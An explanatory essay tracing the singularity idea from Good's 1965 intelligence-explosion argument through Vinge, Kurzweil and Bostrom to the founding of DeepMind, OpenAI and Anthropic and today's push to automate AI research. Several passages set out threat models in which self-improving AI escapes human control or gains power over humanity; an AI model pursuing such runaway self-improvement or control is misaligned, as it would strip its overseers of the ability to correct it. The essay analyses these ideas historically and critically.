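# How the idea of a technological singularity has shaped AI research and views of human intelligence

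## What is the singularity narrative, and how can a story about the future change a science?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future event in which machines become more intelligent than people, take over designing their own successors, and transform the world faster than people can follow or control. The modern form of the idea dates from 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion". Novelists, inventors, philosophers and company heads have since retold it with different mechanisms and dates. In 2026 several leaders of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, announced that the singularity had begun. The phrase "singularity narrative" covers all these stories, in which AI improves itself, surpasses humans and changes the course of history within a short time.

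Arguments about the narrative often mix up whether it is true, whether it has influenced anyone, and whether its influence has been good. Even a false prediction can redirect a field if enough people act on it, and being sound doesn't guarantee that an argument will be read. The philosopher David Chalmers noted in *The Singularity* (2010) that Good's article made little impression when it appeared. For decades the discussion went on mostly outside universities, in internet forums, popular books and privately organised workshops.

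### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". With the steps written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. People will at some point build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine therefore designs machines better than any human can. Since humans designed it, it can design a machine better than itself.
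4. The better machine can do the same in its turn, and so can each of its successors. Intelligence runs away, and human intelligence falls far behind.

This is why Good remarked that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. He opens the paper by claiming that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early, then turns to a theory of how the brain holds memory and meaning.

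A machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity would, by definition, surpass them at design, since design is one of those activities. Good mostly supposed that someone would build such a machine. Chalmers later offered two reasons to grant this. The brain appears to be a machine, so engineers could in principle copy its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it much faster. Neither reason gives a date, and Chalmers was content with "within centuries". He also set aside what he called defeaters: a disaster, a loss of interest, or a deliberate decision to stop.

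Matching human intelligence also does not guarantee surpassing it. Parents produce human-level intelligence by having children, but, as Chalmers observed, they cannot make those children geniuses by getting better at sex. His version of the argument needs an *extendible* method, one that its users can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. He thought that direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution would probably qualify, but that copying a brain would not, because a more faithful copy is no more intelligent than the original.

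### The premise about returns

Good wrote that each machine could design a better one. He did not say how much better, and the explosion depends on it.

Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of intelligence and designs a successor that scores 110. If every later gain is half the size of the one before, the gains run 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and no machine ever scores above 120. If every later gain is instead 50% larger than the one before, the gains run 10, 15, 22.5, 33.75 and so on. Their total passes 1,000 with the tenth gain and keeps growing without limit. Good's description fits both cases, because every machine in them designs a better one.

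Suppose the first gain is *g* and each later gain is *r* times the one before. If *r* is less than 1, the total cannot exceed *g* / (1 − *r*), which is 20 for a first gain of 10 and a ratio of one half. If *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Two further cases show that a ceiling and an explosion are not the only possible outcomes.

| Gain in each generation | Total after 5 | Total after 10 | Total after 20 | Ceiling |
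|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 … (halving) | 19.4 | 19.98 | just under 20 | 20 |
| 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 … (10 divided by the generation's number) | 22.8 | 29.3 | 36.0 | none |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 … (constant) | 50 | 100 | 200 | none |
| 10, 15, 22.5, 33.75 … (growing by half) | 131.9 | 1,133 | 66,485 | none |

With constant gains, the machines eventually pass any given level, but slowly. The total also has no ceiling if gains shrink slowly enough, though the series in the table would need more than 12,000 generations to add its first 100 points. To refute Good, then, a critic has to show that returns diminish fast enough, not just that they diminish.

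The halving example is adapted from Chalmers, who called the missing premise the *proportionality thesis*: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considered it the argument's most crucial assumption and listed ways it might fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, returns might diminish, or a more intelligent system might be no better at designing intelligent systems. In defence, he argued that the thesis needs to hold only for one kind of system that people can build, not every possible system, and only for enough steps to reach superintelligence, perhaps a hundred.

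Chalmers conceded that the answer also depends on how intelligence is measured. Explosive growth on one scale can be gradual on another, such as a logarithmic one, so the numbers are meaningful only if the scale tracks what people ordinarily mean by "more intelligent".

Speed is a separate factor, because a machine that runs faster also finishes its design work sooner. Chalmers traced this "speed explosion" to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, writing in 1985. In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded an institute to study the risks of advanced AI, supposed that computing speed doubles after every two years of work as the researchers experience it. Once the researchers are themselves computers, each doubling halves the calendar time to the next. The waits are then two years, one year, six months, three months and so on, so an infinite number of generations would fit inside four years.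 Chalmers granted that physics would stop the process well short of infinity, but he saw little reason to think that the limit lies anywhere near the human brain. Yudkowsky came to label the 1996 essay obsolete. In a later treatise he recast Good's idea as a problem about growth rates from "cognitive reinvestment". This is again the question of returns, or how much new intelligence a given amount of intelligence produces when it is used to get more.

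### Terms that Good did not have

Later writers named separate ideas within Good's account of an ultraintelligent machine. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, though people dispute which tasks, which humans and how close a match. *Superintelligence* is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Chalmers described it as at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. *Recursive self-improvement* is the process linking the two, in which an AI system builds a better successor, which then builds a better one.

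The three do not necessarily occur together. A laboratory could build an AGI that is bad at improving itself, or whose improvements shrink as in the halving series. The loop could also start without AGI, since it requires only skill at making AI. Chalmers allowed that a system far below human level overall might start it, although he was unsure that any such system exists.

It also matters what AI improves in the feedback loop. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates three loops, in which AI improves software, chip design, or the factories that make chips. Training a new model takes much less time than building a chip plant, so the software loop has the shortest delays, and Forethought expects AI to take it over first. Even if software improvements alone gave returns too weak for an explosion, combining them with improvements in chip design or production might still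 produce one. A forecast of "self-improving AI" is therefore rather hard to check if it doesn't say which loop it means.

### Four versions of the story

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, named the singularity in 1983 and gave its best-known statement ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge (1993) focused on the limit of prediction. He argued that once something more intelligent than humans drives events, "our models must be discarded", and people can predict what follows no better than an animal can predict human affairs. He wrote that science-fiction writers had already felt this limit as an opaque wall across the future. He thought the greater intelligence might come from AI, but also from computer networks, from people merging with machines, or from biologists improving the human brain. Amplifying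 human intelligence, he thought, was probably easier than building AI.

Vinge quoted Good's passage with a condition that others often omit. Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge did not expect the condition to be met, and wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also argued that nobody could stop the development of such machines, because every advance in automation is so valuable economically and militarily that a country that banned it would only hand the advantage to someone else.

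In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly. His evidence was the long-run exponential trend in technological change. He argued in his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that people greatly underestimate future change because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line, so they assume the present pace will continue. He also expected machines to redesign themselves, but only after a long merger of human bodies and brains with technology. Most "human" intelligence would become non-biological, so humans would still exist at the end, in altered form.

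In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, shifted the emphasis again, this time to power. He argued that humans dominate the planet because of a modest advantage in general intelligence, and that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. If people build machines with a similar advantage over humans, human fate will depend on what the machines do. This argument does not require a runaway growth in intelligence, because gorillas would be in the same position if human intelligence had taken ten times as long to evolve.

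Yudkowsky (2007) sorted talk of the singularity into three schools, Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion, which correspond to Kurzweil, Vinge and Good. The schools can conflict, though people often speak as if they supported one another. If Vinge is right that all models fail at the singularity, nobody can extend Kurzweil's curves through it. If chips stopped getting cheaper next year, that would be a problem for Kurzweil but not for Good, since a machine might still find better software. Rapidly diminishing returns to self-improvement would rule out Good's explosion but not Bostrom's worry, as long as machines could still end up well above the human level. When Altman said in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived, he also described it as one continuous exponential with no decisive tipping point, which is much closer to Kurzweil's view than to Good's.

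This looseness matters when we ask how the singularity has influenced researchers. Someone who says "the singularity persuaded me" may have been persuaded by a mechanism, a trend line, a warning, or just a mood, and each would lead to different work.

### How a claim about the future acts on the present

Investors, students choosing a field and officials with a research budget have to judge a technology that does not yet exist by what people promise about it, and their decisions then affect what engineers can build. The *sociology of expectations* is the study of this process. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) proposed that scholars study how people use a picture of the future today to raise resources, coordinate work and manage uncertainty, instead of trying to predict the future themselves. They drew on the sociologist Harro van Lente, who held that a technological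 promise attracts attention, guides effort and makes actions legitimate. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) helped establish the approach as its own field.

A promise attracts money, which pays for staff and equipment. The staff get results, which make the promise more believable to the next investor. Rivals see the investment and join in so as not to miss out. Some of the people who make promises have a stake in the technology, while others sell forecasts for a living. In *The Business of Expectations*, Pollock and Williams found this among analyst firms that advise companies on which technologies to buy.

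An expectation can be strong enough to build a field and still be wrong about what the field will produce. Brown and Michael, who studied xenotransplantation (transplanting animal organs into people), noted that medicine's recent past is full of promises that scientists made enthusiastically and never fulfilled, sometimes badly damaging their reputations. When the next promise arrives, people cite these failures as a reason for caution or to argue that this time is different.

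A *performative expectation* is a prediction that helps bring about what it predicts or otherwise changes the field. *Performativity Untangled* lists at least six senses in which scholars use "performative", from speech acts to theatre. The causal sense is the useful one here. It covers predictions that fulfil themselves and those that defeat themselves, as when a warning leads people to prevent what it warned of.

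The standard example of a prediction changing a field is Moore's law, from the chip industry. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor and later a founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and he expected this to continue. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody explained how this observation became a target. Making a chip takes many interlocking steps, and different firms supply the machines and materials for each. A change to one step requires changes in others, so the firms must plan years ahead without seeing one another's plans. Moore's law gave them a common target. Each firm kept to the schedule because it believed its partners and competitors would too, and the schedule felt like a fact of nature to all of them.

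According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Gordon Moore designed his law as a tool for spurring development, selling chips and beating competitors. Intel depended on other companies for materials and equipment, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry and set up the national and international roadmaps that fixed its pace. Van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes Moore as saying that the law had become something that "almost drove" the industry instead of just recording its progress.

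Mollick (2006) described the same circle, in which predictions become production goals and the goals then confirm the predictions, but found the praise for Moore's law hard to reconcile with its record. Mody, too, noted that people kept reformulating the law to preserve its accuracy. A prediction that is revised to fit the results will look self-fulfilling whether or not it influenced them, so even this example calls for some caution.

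Expectations of this kind are specific, such as a certain number of components by a certain year. A *sociotechnical imaginary* is broader. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim coined the term in 2009 for the way nations tie science to a picture of the society they want. *Shaping the future*, Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne's review of 306 papers that use the concept, gives Jasanoff's 2015 definition: "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures", which people believe they can reach through science and technology. The 2015 version extended the term beyond nations to corporations, professional societies and social movements. *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, from the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society, describes an imaginary as less explicit and less tied to a single issue than a policy agenda. Governments use the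 imagined future to justify new spending on science, and the resulting advances make the governments look like good stewards.

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026), an essay on OpenAI and Anthropic, connects the two concepts by treating the imaginary as the shared vision and expectations as the particular claims that build and sustain it. Once a vision is established, it also narrows the choices people consider, because alternatives stop coming to mind without anyone having to argue against them. But the concept of an imaginary fits only part of the singularity narrative, because an imaginary is by definition a *desirable* future. Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines meets that definition. Vinge, however, thought the period after the singularity might be "pretty bad" and counted human extinction among the possibilities. Fear of such a future can also direct money and talent.

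### A test of influence

It is tempting to find influence wherever a researcher or a company uses the narrative's words. Something stricter is needed, and a claim of influence should meet three conditions:

- **A channel.** Some identifiable route carried the idea to the decision: a person who read it, a grant that someone awarded because of it, or a metric that people built to measure it.
- **The right order in time.** The idea reached the people concerned before they made the decision. A founder who first quotes Good five years after choosing a research goal may be decorating the choice.
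- **A difference to the outcome.** There is some reason to think that things would otherwise have gone another way.

Moore's law clearly meets the first two conditions. The roadmaps were the channel, and the industry published its targets before anyone had made the chips. The third condition is harder to establish. The writer Kevin Kelly has argued that the trend comes from the materials themselves, so people could have done little to speed it up and perhaps not much to slow it down. The historian David Brock thinks the leading firms in effect legislated the law because they needed a way to coordinate. Brock is more convincing about the timing, since dozens of firms that could not see one another's plans are unlikely to have kept the same pace without a common schedule. Nobody disputes that chips would have shrunk at some pace anyway.

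The same difficulty is worse for AI, because companies have ordinary commercial reasons to do many of the things that a believer in the singularity narrative would do. A company might build AI that writes software because its founders read Good and want to start an intelligence explosion, or because programmers are expensive and customers will pay for the product. The product could look the same either way. Better evidence of the narrative's influence would be a choice that went against the company's commercial interests and that only the narrative explains, such as turning down profitable work to pursue self-improving AI sooner. Another would be a difference between laboratories that had the same technology and customers but different beliefs about the future.

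## How did the idea reach the founders of AI laboratories?

In the 1990s the people who took the singularity most seriously met on email lists. One group was the extropians, who hoped technology would lift the limits on human life and ability. In 1991 the extropian Mark Potts defined a "Singularitarian" as anyone who believed in the concept of a singularity. By 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky was using the word for someone who works to bring a singularity about.

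Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* draws on tax filings, archived web pages and list messages, so the dates here are fairly reliable. Yudkowsky posted *The Plan to Singularity* to three of the lists on 1 January 2000. On 27 July he, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and on its tax form they gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". They meant to build this AI themselves. To help, they launched a programming language called Flare in 2001, but they cancelled the project in 2003.

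In those same years Yudkowsky stopped assuming that a superintelligence would automatically be benevolent, and came to think that it might not follow human morality at all. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) he treated benevolence as a design problem. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, traced the later debate's division of superintelligences into friendly and hostile ones back to Yudkowsky's 2001 work, and complained that it turned a political question into a technical one. The Institute also changed its stated aim, which from 2013 was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact". Building one came last on its list of means, to be done "as necessary".

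The Institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005. That winter Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched donations to it up to $100,000, and in February 2006 he joined its board of advisors. In May the Institute held the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford University. It ran a summit every year until 2012, then sold the event and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

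Speaking at the summit did not necessarily mean endorsing the Institute's mission. When staff of the charity evaluator GiveWell questioned the Institute in February 2011, they remarked that many impressive people had loose ties to it but few explicitly endorsed its mission. According to the meeting notes that GiveWell (2011) published, the Institute replied that its two biggest endorsers were Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Institute's staff said Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas and had found none. They were describing their own donor to an evaluator whose recommendation would have brought the Institute money. Tallinn gave a plainer account in a phone call of May 2011, whose transcript Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited together. He said that the Institute was the first group to bring the problem of unfriendly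 AI to his attention, and he put the chance of people dying in an AI disaster "in double digits".

### A name for the goal

The label "artificial general intelligence" came from an overlapping group of people. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book in about 2002 on approaches to AI with broad, human-level abilities. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He emailed friends for a better one, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the alternatives less. One of these, Kurzweil's "strong AI", implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and philosophers already used it for the claim that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

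Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud had used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in an article on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the brain and can serve in nearly any industrial or military operation. The term therefore has two independent origins, but only the second led to its wider use. The date of the book is also unsettled. Goertzel gives 2005, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* dates his popularisation of the term to 2007.

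That same year Goertzel became the Singularity Institute's director of research. The label also appealed to people with no interest in a singularity. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, it caught on among computer scientists who were frustrated at how narrow their field had become. Goertzel liked that it echoed the "g factor" from psychology, though he conceded that no real system is totally general.

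### DeepMind

The singularity narrative's influence is better documented for Legg than for any other founder. He told TIME that he read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* while working as a software engineer, and concluded that there was a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. He took this seriously enough to go back to university, and in 2003 he began a doctorate in Lugano, Switzerland. His thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, won him a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian arm. In 2009, as a postdoctoral researcher in London, he met Demis Hassabis, and in 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman.

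Legg's account of the book relies on his own memory more than twenty years later, but it fits the recorded evidence of his thesis title, the prize and a 2011 interview in which he gave the same date. The book came before his change of career, so the idea made a real difference to what at least one man did.

Kurzweil's trend line influenced Legg more than Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. In 2011 Legg said he expected a human-level system to become superhuman first because the people who understood it would scale it up, and then because it would improve itself. He thought that further progress might then be very fast or might be impossible. He also did not accept the Institute's programme. Before DeepMind existed, he had written that betting everything on one tightly constrained project meant almost certain failure, and that it would be better to back several promising teams and drop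 the ones that stalled. He did agree with the Institute that AI was dangerous, and in 2011 he ranked it as his number one risk for the century.

Legg then passed the idea on through recruitment. He told TIME that he often raised the arrival of AGI and its risks with job applicants to see how they reacted. Many people found such talk "completely bonkers", he said, and he wanted colleagues who could think beyond the state of the art. A laboratory that hires this way will have a larger share of people who believe AGI is coming than the field it hires from.

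Hassabis came to AI through chess, computer games and neuroscience, and Legg's reading is not evidence of what Hassabis read. It is well established that Thiel became one of DeepMind's first investors. The usual story is that Hassabis and Legg used the 2010 summit to reach him and that Hassabis caught his interest by talking about chess, though the chess detail is an anecdote that journalists retell.

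### OpenAI

Elon Musk's enthusiasm for Bostrom's book was on record before OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so the evidence doesn't rely on a later account of his motives. Brundage (2015) noted in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book finished that July, that Musk and Bill Gates had recommended it enthusiastically. Musk had also just given $10 million for research on keeping advanced AI safe, of which $1.5 million was to go to a centre led by Bostrom.

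Sam Altman made the case for moving from worry to action in a May 2015 email to Musk, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman wrote that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Vinge had reasoned the same way about rival countries in 1993. Musk then invited a group of researchers to dinner at the Rosewood hotel in Menlo Park. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025) lists Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei among the guests, and says Musk was concerned that Google would solidify its control over AI.

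Belief in a singularity isn't needed to explain the fear of Google, since rich men have often founded companies to stop a competitor from owning a market. But they have seldom done so by giving their money to a nonprofit, which is how OpenAI began. That choice makes more sense if the founders thought the first such machine would matter far more than an ordinary product. This is evidence about Musk and Altman, but much weaker evidence about the researchers at the table, who may simply have wanted good colleagues and large computers.

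### Anthropic

There are two accounts of how Dario Amodei came to AI, and they are hard to reconcile. His sister Daniela, who co-founded Anthropic with him, told Bloomberg Businessweek that he first became interested in AI after reading Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* at college. The book came out in 2005 and he graduated in 2006, so he could only have read it there near the end of his degree.

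After graduating, however, he spent eight years on biology. He told Big Technology that he moved from theoretical physics to human disease because his father died in 2006 of a rare illness, which a new treatment made mostly curable within four years. Work on cancer proteins at Stanford then persuaded him that biology was too complex for people to understand unaided, and AI seemed like the only technology that could help. In November 2014 he joined the Chinese company Baidu, where he saw speech recognition improve smoothly as his team added data and computing power. He and others later developed this observation into scaling laws.

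Kurzweil's book meets two conditions of the test of influence, because it had a route to Amodei and came early enough, but there is little sign that it changed what he did. If the book had been decisive, it would be hard to explain why he dissected salamander retinas at Princeton. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that Amodei makes Kurzweil's argument about the deceptive early stretch of an exponential curve when he says that two years before it goes "totally crazy it looks like it's just starting", and that he now has his own measurements to support it.

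Amodei also encountered the Singularity Institute's ideas directly, and he was unimpressed. On the 2011 call with Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, Tallinn compared the Institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or one quite different from what anyone imagined, and that the actions people associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. He thought the concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that most probably neither would apply to what actually happened. He stayed in these circles, however. GiveWell (2012) lists him in a group conversation with Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, who both became known for AI safety research, and in 2016 he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

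Amodei's break with OpenAI in December 2020 had causes within the company. He had led the development of the language model GPT-3 but did not control when the company released its models or how it presented itself, and he told Big Technology that a company's leaders have to be trustworthy people with sincere motives. Some at OpenAI saw his concern with safety as a way to gain control of the company. The dispute can be explained without a theory of the singularity, but its severity suggests that the people involved did not consider the technology ordinary. Jack Clark, who left with him, said that Amodei looked at the technology "and assumed it would work", and that anyone who assumes this has to worry about safety.

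Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and an early investor, urged Amodei to set up Anthropic as a conventional start-up. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that Amodei refused and made it a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission. Some of his colleagues wanted a nonprofit, which he also rejected.

### What twenty researchers read

Founders are few and unusual, and journalists ask them for origin stories. There is less evidence about ordinary researchers. *What AI researchers read* is the most direct, a pilot study in which Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty practising AI researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading. From the interviews and existing evidence, they proposed that literature plays a part in six areas: research focus, career choice, community formation, science communication, ethical thinking, and the modelling of social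 and technical futures.

Most examples of fiction influencing researchers are modest. In *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (Dillon, 2022), a researcher in network technology said that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* did not give his team its ideas but made them think about a "cooler interface". Another said Isaac Asimov's robot stories made her want to work in cognitive robotics. A third, who works on computers that respond to emotion, credited Agatha Christie with improving her grasp of human behaviour. One major British AI centre has named two common rooms after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, which a researcher there took as a signal that she ought to read them. In Dillon's view, shared books hold a community together but may also keep people out, particularly when white Anglo-American men wrote most of them.

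Twenty interviews can reveal kinds of influence but not how common each kind is. If one AI researcher in ten had chosen the career because of a book, a random sample of twenty would include at least one such person 88% of the time, so the study was likely to detect any fairly common effect. But if ten of the twenty had reported some effect, the true share could plausibly be between about 27% and 73%. The study also had no comparison group and relied on people's memories of why they did things. Most importantly, it covered literature in general, so a researcher inspired by Asimov may never have thought about an intelligence explosion.

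Dillon called for larger studies and warned that claims of direct influence are often apocryphal. Arthur C. Clarke, for example, proposed the communications satellite in a letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, though people commonly credit his fiction with inventing it. In astronomy, Stanway (2022) ran two surveys for *Evidencing the Interaction Between Science Fiction Enthusiasm and Career Aspirations* because the link between science fiction and careers in astrophysics rested on anecdote. A similar survey of AI researchers could ask about Kurzweil and Bostrom as well as Asimov, and would cost very little.

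### An older goal

None of these founders needed the idea of a singularity to arrive at the goal of human-level AI. Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that he hoped machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields. Five years later, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund the Dartmouth College summer workshop that gave AI its name. Their premise was that intelligence can be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". They listed self-improvement among their seven proposed topics, a decade before Good's paper. On this account, DeepMind and OpenAI took up the field's original goal once computers were fast enough, and ambitious young programmers happened to be reading Kurzweil's books at the time.

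The account is right about where the goal came from but weaker on why these particular people revived it. By 2000 most researchers worked on specific tasks such as chess or medical diagnosis, and serious talk of human-level AI could damage a reputation. Legg told TIME that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent figures in machine learning, had thought his forecast "pretty crazy" before they changed their minds in 2023. Readers of Kurzweil still held to the Dartmouth goal when the researchers with the best claim to be continuing Dartmouth's work had largely put it aside.

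Fiction also influenced Minsky, who attended the Dartmouth workshop. *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence* includes his own account that Asimov's 1942 robot story *Runaround* left him permanently wondering how minds might work. The same essay cautions against treating AI researchers, or even transhumanists, as a united group. That caution also applies to critics who trace all these circles to one ideology with eugenic roots.

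The singularity narrative mainly added a view of the stakes. The Dartmouth group was already impatient, hoping for a significant advance in one summer, but nobody there argued that the order of arrival would decide the future. Bostrom did argue this. He thought a single project might get far enough ahead to achieve its goals on a global scale, whatever those goals were. According to Brundage, the economist Robin Hanson replied that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so there is no one place to improve it and one project could not plausibly outrun the world. People who feared advanced AI and sided with Bostrom had a reason to found a laboratory and build it before Google did. If Hanson is right, that reason is much weaker.

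The stakes also changed what counted as a sensible use of money. Karnofsky suggested to Tallinn that the Singularity Institute should prove itself by selling something useful along the way, such as speech recognition or translation software. Tallinn answered that he was like a man with a terminal disease, and that nobody demands a second application from a cure. An ordinary investor could not reason like this. A donor who accepts a double-digit chance of catastrophe can hardly avoid it, and a small group of such donors paid for one organisation after another:

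| Funder | To the Singularity Institute | To the laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel | Matched up to $100,000, 2005–06 | Early investor in DeepMind; among OpenAI's first donors |
| Jaan Tallinn | Matched up to $125,000 with Edwin Evans, 2010–11 | Led Anthropic's first round of $124 million, 2021; joined its second |
| Open Philanthropy | Over $14.7 million by July 2022 | $30 million to OpenAI |

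The figures for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of GiveWell, come from EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* and from Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, which dates the OpenAI grant to 2016. After the exchange with Tallinn, Karnofsky, who came to run the foundation, wrote that he still disagreed with the Institute's thinking about friendliness. *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* reproduces his remarks. In 2012 he explained publicly why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute. Although it had not persuaded him of its solution, he went on to spend far more on the problem than Thiel or Tallinn had given in those early fundraisers.

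Tallinn is the most direct documented link between the narrative and a laboratory. He said in 2011 that the Institute had alerted him to the danger, and ten years later he led the first investment round in Anthropic, as the company announced at the time. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist later convicted of fraud, led the second, according to Anthropic. It is harder to say whether the company would have found other backers. Schmidt also joined the first round, and he told Big Technology that with no revenue, market or product to judge, he had backed Amodei as a person.

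By 2025 Anthropic had raised nearly $20 billion, including $8 billion from Amazon and $3 billion from Google. Amodei told investors that his team could build leading models at a tenth of the usual cost, which would appeal even to those who had never heard of I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion.

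## Which research goals does it now set, and which does it crowd out?

In 2000 the Singularity Institute's three founders set out to create a self-improving AI, starting with a programming language they never finished. By 2026 companies with billions of dollars to spend had taken up the same aim, and OpenAI had given dates for achieving it.

### Research automation with a deadline

OpenAI aims for *research automation*, the use of AI systems to do AI research and engineering. Harvey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* that Altman had promised an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, gave March 2028 as the date for the second. The Information noted at the time that an AI able to improve itself had long been the "holy grail" for companies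 like OpenAI.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had its intern, which *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The researcher due in 2028 would also set its own research questions (Fortune, 2026). That would be a large step, since people at OpenAI still choose the priorities and judge the results. They also had to intervene at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Agents now finish 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

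In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) put building an automated researcher first among OpenAI's three "north stars" and called it by far the most urgent. The other two were spreading the benefits of scientific progress and giving everyone a personal AGI. He also wrote that machines are starting to exceed human intelligence in line with Kurzweil's predictions.

Pachocki said OpenAI believes it could make its models better at mathematics research with more focus, but doesn't prioritize this because it considers recursive self-improvement and automating safety research more urgent. Laboratories seldom document so directly that one goal has displaced another. The goals compete for the same computers. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons in August 2026, the computing power researchers used for training experiments on them fell by 59% in a week, and other models took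 up about 85% of the freed capacity.

Anthropic has set no such date. *When AI builds itself*, published by the company, describes recursive self-improvement as where current trends lead if they go far enough, but adds that it is "not inevitable". By May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. Anthropic thinks people still have an advantage in research taste, which means judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Making a machine good at this is now a research goal in itself, one that few laboratories would need if they only wanted to sell programming tools.

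Investors have also funded companies that work almost entirely on AI that improves AI. The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million* (2026) describes Recursive Superintelligence, which plans to make the self-improvement loop itself its product. Dina (2026), in *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI*, reported on a firm that wants to sell such research to everyone. Jeff Dean, long Google's most prominent engineer, left to found Discovery Loop with three colleagues. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) wrote that the company had already run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops.

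| Company | Founders | Money | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive Superintelligence | Former staff of Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Salesforce and others | $650 million, at a value of $4.65 billion | AI that improves itself in an open-ended loop |
| Mirendil | Two former Anthropic researchers | $200 million, at a value of $1 billion | Self-improving AI research for sale |
| Discovery Loop | Dean and three colleagues | $1.2 billion | AI that solves problems in machine learning, science and engineering |

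Recursive Superintelligence had fewer than 30 employees and no released product when it reached that price, or more than $155 million per employee. Its investors were paying for what the company was expected to achieve and for the reputations of the people who expected it.

### Would they have done it anyway?

Coding agents, which write and run software on their own, sell well. A company that improves them for its customers also speeds up its own engineers' work, so it could end up automating research even without the influence of Good's ideas.

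The dates don't quite fit that explanation, because the goal is older than the market for coding agents. In July 2023, when its main product was a chatbot, OpenAI formed a team to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured, but dissolved it ten months later. Pachocki's reference to Kurzweil and the staff's vocabulary also show how the idea of a singularity reached OpenAI. Under the test set out earlier, the remaining question is whether things would have gone differently without that idea.

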